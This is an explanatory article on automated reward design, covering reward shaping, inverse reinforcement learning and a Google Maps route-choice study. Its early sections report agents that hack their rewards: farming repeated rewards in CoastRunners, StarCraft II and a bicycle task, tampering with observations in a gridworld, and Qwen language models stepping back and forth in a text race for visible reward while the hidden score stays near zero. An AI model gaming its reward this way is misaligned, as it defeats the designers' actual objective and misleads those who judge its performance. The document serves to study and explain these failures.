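# Automated reward design: inverse reinforcement learning and intrinsic rewards

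## Reward functions and what goes wrong when people write them

Automated reward design is a family of methods for producing all or part of a reinforcement learning agent's reward function without a person writing every term by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment by trial and error, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The reward function is the rule that determines the number. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to beat champions at Go and to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, and it is now central to training large language models. An agent gets better at whatever its reward function rewards, and people often write functions that reward the wrong thing.

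### A corridor with three cells

Suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a corridor with three cells in a row: A, B and Goal. Its position is the *state*. It has two *actions*, left and right, and moving left from A leaves it in A because there is a wall. The *transitions* are the rule for which state comes next. They are certain here, but in general they are probabilities. Entering Goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

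A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Comparing policies takes a single score for a whole run, and the usual one is the *return*, a sum in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by a *discount factor* γ:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, walking straight from A to Goal gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from there, so under "always go right" A has value 9 and B has value 10. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and then follows the policy. Going left from B is therefore worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, less than the 10 for going right. An *optimal policy* gets the highest possible value from every state, and in this corridor it is "always go right".

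*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete response. Developers commonly set γ to 1 because responses have finite length. They typically give no reward until the end, when either a checker marks the answer right or wrong or a learned model scores it.

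### Where the reward and the objective part

These definitions leave out the designer's objective, which is what the people building the agent want from it. The reward function is someone's attempt to write that objective down. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) illustrated the distinction with small grid environments that keep two scores: a reward function that the agent observes, and a hidden performance function that measures how well the agent does what the designers want. They call a difference between the two a specification problem, and it does harm when it changes the agent's behavior.

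Designers usually have a good reason to write a reward that doesn't match their objective, because the reward that matches it best tends to be rare. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily detect the final victory, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that victory is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. So designers add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

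Suppose the corridor's designer worries that the agent will take too long to stumble on Goal, and adds a bonus of 4.5 for each entry into B. B is on the way, so this looks like encouragement. Going straight to Goal now returns 4.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 13.5. But the agent can also step into B, back to A, into B again, and so on without end, collecting 4.5 on every other step:

4.5 + 0.9² × 4.5 + 0.9⁴ × 4.5 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 23.7

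The optimal policy is now to shuttle between A and B and never enter Goal. This happens only when the bonus exceeds about 2.1. With a bonus of 2, entering Goal still gives the higher return, 11 against roughly 10.5, so a designer who had tried only that bonus would not have noticed the problem.

Real agents have done the same. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose score comes from hitting targets along the course. The trained agent circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. Its boat caught fire and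 rammed other boats, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. In the battle game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would let the shields recover and then shoot them down again instead of destroying the units.

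This is farming, in which an agent repeats a rewarded event to collect the reward without advancing the task. It is one form of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Tampering is a different form, in which the agent changes the reward function or the information it reads. One of the gridworlds rewards an agent for the number of tomato plants that look watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, it observes every plant as watered and receives the full reward while the plants dry out.

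A better learning algorithm does not protect against errors in the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss, so getting the reward right matters more as algorithms improve. It also notes that someone who only wants to test a learning algorithm can see such an exploit as a good result, since the algorithm did maximise the reward it was given and the fault lies in the specification.

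Language models can also learn to collect reward without doing the intended task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text, including Boat Race, where the agent should sail clockwise round a track. The agent receives a reward of 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction, and can collect it again by stepping off the tile and back on. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on this visible reward. All four learned to step back and forth, and the two largest reached a visible reward of about 22 with a hidden score near 0. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed proper laps without any training on the task, for a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The visible reward therefore barely distinguished stepping back and forth from completing laps. The prompts did not state the aim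 of the race, which might explain some of the failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told a sibling model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the Thinking model scored without that instruction.

Skalse and colleagues call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. They prove that when the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a stand-in can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, there is some pair of policies for which switching from one to the other raises the stand-in's expected return and lowers the true one, though training may never make that switch. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. The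 exception for rewards that rank policies identically also covers many rewards, because there is a recipe for producing them.

### Potential shaping

The corridor bonus goes wrong because the agent collects 4.5 for entering B and keeps it on leaving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out how to take the money back. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then add to the reward for each step from a state s to a state s′ the amount

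F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let Φ(B) = 5 and let Φ be 0 elsewhere. Entering B from A gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, the same as the old bonus. Leaving B in either direction now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. Going from A to B and back adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 to the discounted return, so the agent gains nothing by shuttling between them. The path from A through B to Goal also adds 0, which leaves the agent with the 9 it would have received without shaping.

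The cancellation is general. Take any run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and add up the shaping payments with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential at each intermediate step is added once and subtracted once, with the same power of γ, so it cancels and only the first and last terms remain. The first term, Φ(s₀), depends on where the run starts, which the agent doesn't choose. If the last term vanishes, shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy, so it cannot change which policy has the highest return. Starting from B, for example, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −5 whether the agent goes to Goal or shuttles forever. Klassen notes that the identity holds for every policy, not just the best one, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under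 the original.

The guarantee therefore depends on eliminating the term γⁿΦ(sₙ). In runs that never end, the term shrinks to 0 if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For runs that end, the standard method is to set Φ to 0 in every terminal state. If Goal instead has a potential of −20, walking to Goal returns 9 − 0.81 × 20 = −7.2 while shuttling still returns 0, so the agent does best by never finishing. A time limit raises the same problem, because the agent can influence which state it is in when time runs out. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits Grześ with the fix, which is to count the potential as 0 at whatever state the episode ends in. Without discounting (γ = 1), the original theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final, reward-free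 state. The corridor violates this assumption because an agent can shuttle in it forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, the only reward changes guaranteed to be safe are additions in the potential form and multiplication of all rewards by a positive number. Other additions can be harmless, as the plain bonus of 2 is in the corridor, but confirming this requires knowing the corridor's layout and its other rewards.

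Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can speed up learning. If the designer knew the true values and set Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, each correct step would give a reward of exactly 0, and each mistake would bring an immediate penalty: 1.9 for turning back from B, or 0.9 for bumping into the wall at A. The agent could then choose the best action without looking ahead. Nobody has the true values in advance, but a rough estimate helps. In the 1999 experiments, on grids where moves sometimes went astray, potentials based on the estimated distance to the goal cut learning time substantially. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of action values already include Φ.

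| Reward function | Return for walking from A to Goal | Return for shuttling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for Goal | 9 | 0 |
| The same, plus 4.5 for each entry into B | 13.5 | about 23.7 |
| The same as the top row, plus shaping with Φ(B) = 5 | 9 | 0 |
| The same as the top row, plus shaping with Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 | 0 | −9 |

A first guess can also mislead an agent for a while. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid with lava in it, where the potential Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava ends the episode and raises the potential from −0.5 to 0, the value for a terminal state, which gives a shaping reward of 0.5. The best step forward gives at most about 0.12. Over a complete episode, dying and succeeding give the same total shaping reward, as the theorem requires,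 and only the task's own reward separates them. Until the agent finds that reward, its largest immediate reward comes from the lava. The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how long an agent takes to find it.

Some additions to a reward, then, are harmless, and a designer can know this without knowing the environment. The same algebra also limits what anyone can infer about a reward from behaviour. Someone who watches an agent walk from A through B to Goal cannot tell whether it earns 10 for Goal and nothing else, or also earns 4.5 for entering B and loses 5 for leaving, because both rewards make the walk optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that watching the agent's mistakes wouldn't distinguish the two rewards either, under a standard model in which worse actions are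 less likely but still possible.

### Three ways to avoid writing the whole reward

Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, even if that reward is bad. If the designer was wrong to assign a reward of 10 to Goal, the shaped agent will still walk to Goal, perhaps sooner. Finding a good original reward is a separate problem, and researchers have proposed ways to automate different parts of it.

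In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm observes a demonstrator, a person or system that already does the task, and looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The aim is to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. This is attractive in cases like CoastRunners, where OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, reasoning that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course.

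Other researchers keep the reward that scores the task itself, the *extrinsic reward*, and add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own experience or internal state. It might earn something for reaching a state it has rarely visited, or for meeting an event that it predicted badly. The agent then trains on

extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β, the bonus weight, sets how much the addition counts. Here the designer is asking what the agent should do while the task pays nothing, which in a game like NetHack is nearly all the time. As Forbes and colleagues note, these payments almost never depend on a single step alone (whether a state is novel depends on everything that came before), so the 1999 theorem does not cover them as it stands, and turning them into potentials takes further work.

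The remaining proposal is to search for a reward function automatically. A program generates candidates, trains an agent on each, scores the trained agents against the designer's objective, and uses the scores to pick or improve the candidates. Because candidates are judged by the agents they produce, the best one may look nothing like the objective. Someone still has to supply the score that guides the search. Language models can write the candidates, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the generated rewards in its experiments do not follow the potential form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. If such a reward includes a bonus at every step, the agent can sometimes collect more reward by delaying the end of the task.

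## The case for inferring rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the fact that people can often do a task well without being able to write a reward function for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, the number of lane changes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify the weights. The aim is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a learning algorithm needs it as a function of positions and speeds. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teach a teenager to drive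 by demonstrating.

Ng and Russell (2000) formulated the problem in its present form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The designer knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and must infer the reward from either the demonstrator's whole policy or a record of some runs. Control theorists had worked on a version of this problem since 1964, when Rudolf Kálmán posed it for linear control systems. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to maximise.

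Abbeel and Ng justified inferring a reward and training an agent on it, rather than having the agent copy the demonstrator, by noting that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) makes the point about compactness for road networks. In a network of 1,000 road segments, each with three possible turns at its end, a reward table needs 3,000 numbers, one per turn. The same table works for every destination, because the planner takes the destination as a separate input. A policy needs the probability of each turn for every destination, which takes 3 million numbers. The reward should also remain useful after some changes to the network. If a road closes, a planner can use the reward table to find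 the next best route, while the old policy would still direct drivers to the closed road.

### Copying the demonstrator directly

The direct alternative is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. It needs no knowledge of the transitions, and it takes little computation because it involves no reinforcement learning, whereas most IRL algorithms have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem every time they update the reward estimate.

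Copying a demonstrator's actions works poorly in states the demonstrator never visited. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 by 128 grid in which the hidden reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent was in. One baseline copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. It had to learn actions for 16,384 separate cells, while an algorithm that infers the reward has only 64 weights to estimate and can then plan a sensible action in a cell that no demonstration passed through.

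Small mistakes also compound. If a driving policy cloned from demonstrations drifts slightly off course, it reaches a position that a good driver would not have been in, has no example to follow there, and drifts further. Barnes and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. The usual fix is to have the expert label the states that the learner actually reaches, which works if the expert remains available. Evidence from driving suggests that a reward also helps. Rawat and Rust report that Lu and colleagues (2023) had 38 per cent fewer safety failures when they combined imitation with reinforcement learning than with imitation alone. That comparison supports training on some reward as well as on examples, but it does not test whether a reward inferred from the examples would be good enough.

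### Finding a reward that fits

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator who acts optimally. Under the right reward, then, every action the demonstrator takes must be worth at least as much as any alternative. Take the corridor from the previous section, with γ = 0.9 and a demonstrator who always goes right, and write r_A, r_B and r_G for the unknown rewards of a step that ends in A, in B or in Goal. Going left from either cell ends in A, and from there the demonstrator's policy leads through B to Goal. So the reward must satisfy

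in B: r_G ≥ r_A + 0.9 r_B + 0.81 r_G

in A: r_B + 0.9 r_G ≥ r_A + 0.9 r_B + 0.81 r_G

Checking single departures like these is enough, because a policy is optimal if no single change of action can improve it. The designer's reward of 10 for Goal and 0 elsewhere passes this check, since 10 and 9 both exceed 8.1. But a reward of 0 for everything also passes, because it makes all policies equally good.

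To rule out such empty answers, Ng and Russell added a preference for rewards that make the demonstrator's choices look clearly right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the formula. Each state has a gap between the value of the demonstrator's action and that of the next best one. The method chooses rewards that maximise the sum of these gaps minus a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple answers. A cap on the size of each reward stops the gaps from growing without limit. Everything in this problem is linear, or can be made so, and standard linear programming software solves it quickly.

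In the corridor, the gaps add up to 0.28 r_G − 0.8 r_B − 2 r_A. With a cap of 10 and a penalty of 1 per unit of reward, the best solution is a reward of −10 for any step that ends in A and 0 for every other step. This reward explains the walk to the right by a margin of 10 in both cells. But it is not what the designer intended, because an agent that could stand still in B would have no reason to enter Goal.

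Abbeel and Ng found a way to guarantee good behaviour without settling which reward is correct. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features* of the state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights and μ(π) lists how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average, with the usual discounting. If the agent's feature totals are close to the demonstrator's, μ_E, the two returns must be close as well, whatever the weights are:

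|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature totals. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, trains an agent to be optimal for those weights, and adds the new policy to the collection. It stops when no weights leave the demonstrator ahead by more than a small amount ε. The designer can inspect the collected policies and choose one, or draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's.

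Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that with k features

2k × ln(2k / δ) / (ε² × (1 − γ)²)

demonstrations are enough for the agent to come within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability 1 − δ. Because ε is squared, halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the number of demonstrations. The number of states does not appear in the formula, which is the compactness argument in mathematical form. The guarantee is loose, though. For the grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, allowing a shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible return with 95 per cent confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. And the promise covers performance only. Abbeel and Ng say plainly that their method may never recover the demonstrator's reward.

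### Demonstrators who sometimes choose the worse option

Real demonstrations rarely fit the assumption that the demonstrator always chooses the option with the highest reward. Suppose drivers can take a 20-minute route or a 30-minute one, and take the shorter in 8 cases out of 10. If their reward penalizes travel time even slightly, the other two choices were mistakes, but if it ignores travel time, the uneven split is hard to explain. IRL therefore needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward, that allows for both kinds of choice.

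The usual assumption is that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If each minute costs c, the two routes have rewards of −20c and −30c, and the odds in favour of the shorter one are

e^(−20c) / e^(−30c) = e^(10c)

The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so c = ln 4 / 10, about 0.139. We can now apply the model to routes that nobody has compared. A route that is 5 minutes shorter has odds of e^(5c) = 2, so drivers should choose it two times in three. If the route is 15 minutes shorter, the odds are 8, so they should choose it eight times in nine.

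The figure of 0.139 is the penalty for a minute of delay multiplied by the *rationality parameter* η, which measures how strongly a noisy demonstrator favours better options (zero means random choice). It has no natural unit because drivers who dislike delay a little and choose carefully produce the same data as drivers who dislike it a lot and choose carelessly. Analysts usually set η to 1 and treat the result as a relative penalty.

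Ramachandran and Amir (2007) built Bayesian IRL on a rule of this kind. They start with a prior probability for each candidate reward function, multiply it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and rescale to get a posterior. Suppose the only candidates for the penalty per minute are 0, 0.139 and 0.3, with equal prior probabilities. After ten trips with an 8 to 2 split, the posterior probability of 0.139 is about 73 per cent, and there is still an 11 per cent chance that drivers do not care about time at all. With realistic numbers of candidates, the sum used for rescaling has too many terms to compute, so the algorithm draws samples from the posterior instead. Rawat and Rust note that Ramachandran and Amir also recovered Ng and Russell's margin rule as a special case, which gives the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with many zeros.

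Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential rule to whole paths instead of single actions:

P(path) = e^(reward of path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. They justified this form by the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread distribution that fits what is known, because it assumes the least beyond the data. Suppose there is a third route that takes 25 minutes, and we know only that trips average 22 minutes. Drivers might split 80 to 20 between the shortest and longest routes, 60 to 40 between the shortest and middle ones, or in many other ways. The maximum-entropy split is about 68, 24 and 8 per cent, from shortest to longest. It has exactly the exponential form, with a cost per minute of 0.212. The average trip is as long as before, but the inferred cost has risen by half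 because the drivers had another option. An analyst who is wrong about which routes people considered will therefore infer the wrong values.

### Following the gradient

With two routes, a little algebra gives the answer. Larger problems need an algorithm that improves a guess, and in maximum-entropy IRL the improvement has a simple form. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. Drivers in the two-route example average 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30 = 22 minutes, so the log-likelihood per trip is

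L(c) = −22c − ln(e^(−20c) + e^(−30c))

and its slope is

dL/dc = (minutes the model expects) − 22

If the model's drivers spend longer on the road than real drivers do, the current estimate of c, the penalty per minute, must be too low, so the algorithm raises it. The algorithm lowers c if they spend less time than real drivers.

| Cost per minute c | Model's share for the 20-minute route | Minutes the model expects | Slope |
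|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 | +3.0 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 22.7 | +0.7 |
| 0.139 | 80% | 22.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 21.2 | −0.8 |

With many features, the gradient of the log-likelihood for each weight is likewise the demonstrator's average total for that feature minus the model's, and it is zero when the two match. Abbeel and Ng aimed for the same match, but maximum-entropy IRL reaches it with a single set of weights and a single probabilistic policy instead of the mixture of policies their method needs.

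The expensive part is finding what the model expects, because a road network has far too many paths to list. The algorithm works backwards from the destination, where the value is 0, and gives every other state the value

V(s) = ln Σ exp(reward of the action + V(next state))

where the sum runs over the available actions. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials behaves like a softened maximum, so each state's value reflects all the onward routes, with the good ones counting most. These values give the probability of every turn. A forward pass then sends imaginary travellers out from the origin and adds up the features they meet. After comparing the totals with the real ones, the algorithm adjusts the weights and starts again.

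Bayesian IRL and maximum-entropy IRL make the same predictions for a single choice between two routes, but they can differ when there are several junctions. Suppose three routes take equally long. One turns left at the first junction, while the other two turn right and separate later. Bayesian IRL scores each turn by the best route beyond it, so it predicts that half the traffic goes left and a quarter takes each of the right-hand routes. Maximum-entropy IRL predicts that a third of the traffic takes each route because it compares complete routes.

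The 2008 version also had a flaw in environments with random transitions. It treated random outcomes as though the demonstrator could influence them, which biased the model towards risky actions. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described the corrected version as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

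### Using a classifier as the reward

The backward pass needs the transition probabilities, which nobody has for a robot handling cloth or a car in traffic. Ho and Ermon (2016) avoided the backward pass with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method adapted from image generation. They trained a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's. The agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Training alternates between the two. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, which the agent then learns to remove.

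In Rawat and Rust's account, this relaxes the matching of hand-chosen features into a comparison of how often each party takes each action in each state. The best possible discriminator gives a step the score

D = (demonstrator's frequency) / (demonstrator's frequency + agent's frequency)

If an action in a given state makes up 3 per cent of the demonstrator's steps and 1 per cent of the agent's, D is 0.75, and the agent has an incentive to take that action more often in that state. When the frequencies match everywhere, D is 0.5 for every step.

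GAIL therefore needs only samples of behaviour, but it produces a policy without a reusable reward, which was part of IRL's appeal. By the end of successful training, the discriminator gives the same score whatever the agent does, so its score is no longer useful as a reward elsewhere. Adversarial IRL, a later variant, changes the form of the discriminator to try to extract a reusable reward.

### The same model in economics

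Economists had been fitting nearly the same model since the 1980s. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a city bus company, decided when to replace engines. Replacing an engine costs money now, and keeping an old one risks higher costs later. Rust used records of Zurcher's decisions to estimate the costs that would make them sensible. Economists call this a *dynamic discrete choice* model. It is dynamic because each decision affects later ones, and discrete because there are only a few options.

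In such a model, people always pick the option with the highest total reward, so their decisions are not noisy. The total is the modelled reward plus a private shock for each option, which the analyst cannot see. For example, a driver might take the 30-minute route because they need petrol from a station along the way. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the probability the analyst assigns to each choice has exactly the exponential form.

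In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves the equivalence step by step. In the machine-learning version, the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for keeping its choices random. In the economic version, it maximises reward plus Gumbel shocks. When the bonus and the shocks have matching scales, both versions give the same equation for the value of an action and the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data on states and actions could show which is true. They would still lead to different advice. An economist would not try to correct the driver who detoured for petrol, while someone who regarded the detour as noise might.

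IRL researchers mostly want to use the estimated rewards to train an agent, while economists want to predict what people will do when the rules change. Such predictions test the claim that rewards transfer. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish households wanted from cars when Denmark had very high taxes on new ones, and then simulated other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Experiments have tested similar predictions. Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model to the control group of a school-subsidy experiment in Mexico, and it accurately predicted how families who received the subsidy would change their behaviour.

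Transport researchers use their own version, called recursive logit, which assigns probabilities to successive turns using the same backward calculation as maximum-entropy IRL. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews the connection and describes the problem of overlapping routes, which transport researchers have studied for decades. In the earlier example with three equally long routes, the two on the right might be identical apart from one side street. A model that treats them as separate options predicts that two-thirds of the traffic will go right, and adding more side streets would increase that share. Economists have devised corrections for this, such as models in which similar routes share part of their shock.

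### IRL as classification and regression

Rust's method had the same bottleneck as maximum-entropy IRL, since it solved the whole decision problem again for every guess at the reward. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed that an analyst can avoid this by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and working back from them to the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops this idea into a general procedure that uses standard machine-learning tools.

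If a classifier is trained to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, the logarithm of its predicted probability, ln π(a|s), is a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. The exponentials of these rewards in any state add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state has a softened value of 0. Future states therefore don't affect the model's choice probabilities, which equal π. In the two-route example, the rewards are ln 0.8 = −0.22 and ln 0.2 = −1.61.

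This explains almost nothing, since it amounts to saying that drivers like doing what they do. To explain more, the analyst has to add outside knowledge. The simplest kind is the reward of one action in every state. For example, doing nothing might always be worth 0. If the 30-minute route is worth 0, the 20-minute one is worth −0.22 + 1.61 = 1.39, which is ln 4, or 0.139 for each of the ten minutes saved. More generally, the analyst can fix the average reward in each state, g(s), under some reference policy μ.

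With a single decision, subtraction is all it takes. In longer problems, the log-probability of an action mixes its immediate reward with the value of whatever it leads to, and a second stage separates them by solving

Q(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × (expected Q in the next state, if μ chooses the action)

The method starts with Q = 0 everywhere. It computes the right-hand side for each recorded step using the current Q, fits a regression to the results, takes the fitted function as the new Q, and repeats. The reward is then Q(s, a) minus the average of Q in that state under μ, plus g(s). The procedure is one classification followed by a few regressions on recorded data, with no simulator and no agent to train.

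The accompanying theorem bounds the error in the reward by the errors of the classifier and the regressions, multiplied by factors that grow as γ approaches 1 and as the reference policy strays from actions the demonstrator took. Very consistent demonstrators are a problem. If someone takes an action one time in a hundred and the classifier estimates one time in a thousand, the inferred reward is off by ln 10, about 2.3.

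In simulations, the method compared well with DeepPQR, an earlier neural-network method that learns one of its components only from steps where the demonstrator took the action whose reward is assumed to be 0. With 2,500 demonstrations and 40 possible actions, that action became rare, and DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward rose above 4, while the new method's stayed below 0.5. The simulated demonstrators followed the assumed choice rule, and the action assumed to be worth 0 really was worth 0. Rawat and Rust call the zero-reward assumption far from innocuous. If it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but gives wrong predictions when circumstances change.

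The second stage is unnecessary in one common case, when the environment stays the same and the question is only which of two policies the demonstrator would prefer. The log-probabilities alone then give the right difference in value.

### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to route recommendation in Google Maps, in what they believed to be the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Their road graph had about 200 million states. The demonstrations were trips that users took over two weeks with navigation switched on. The team trained on 110 million of these trips and tested on 10 million from different dates.

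Google had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. A reward gives each stretch of road a fixed weight, which Google can compute once and store. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary shortest-path search quickly finds the best route. A learned policy would have to run again for every request, at every turn along the route.

The baseline was a hand-written reward that combined predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The main measure was how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's entire route.

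| Reward for driving routes, worldwide | Exact matches | Average overlap with the driven route |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Inferred by IRL | 49.6% | 72.1% |

Barnes and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.9 per cent over the hand-tuned reward, or nearly 7 more exact matches in every 100 trips. For mopeds and scooters the relative gain was 24.1 per cent, but that figure covers only nine metropolitan areas because worldwide data did not exist.

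Several of the methods described above are special cases of a single algorithm, which Barnes and colleagues call receding horizon inverse planning. It models a traveller who weighs up all routes for the next H turns and assumes the single best route after that. The algorithm reduces to a margin method when H = 0, Bayesian IRL when H = 1, and maximum-entropy IRL when H has no limit. With H = 10, it gave the best routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too.

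A limited horizon also keeps the total weight of all paths finite. Maximum-entropy IRL sums the weights of all possible paths, including ones that go round in circles. If every segment leads to three others and has a reward of −c, the number of paths triples with each added segment while the weight of each path shrinks by a factor of e^c, so without a limit the sum is finite only when c exceeds ln 3, about 1.1. On the real network, training became unstable when rewards drifted too close to zero.

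The choice of algorithm mattered much less than the form of the reward. With the same large reward model, the new method matched 50.3 per cent of driving routes in the nine test areas and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1 per cent. When the new method could only reweight a list of road features, it matched 45.5 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the hand-tuned reward. Most of the improvement came from the large model, which has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

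Some of those adjustments correct errors in the map rather than capture preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the hand-tuned reward sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The IRL model learned a large positive adjustment for that stretch because people drove through it. This correction is useful, but it has no bearing on any other road. The models that Barnes and colleagues trained for particular regions also did worse outside them. In this study, the learned reward carried over well to new pairs of origins and destinations on known roads.

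Here too, the team used IRL to correct a hand-written reward rather than replace it, starting training from the travel-time-and-penalties formula and adjusting it to fit the demonstrations. Since users had the app's directions in front of them while they drove, some of the routes they demonstrated were presumably ones Google had suggested. A higher match rate means that the model predicts driving better, but the study did not measure whether travellers were happier with their routes.

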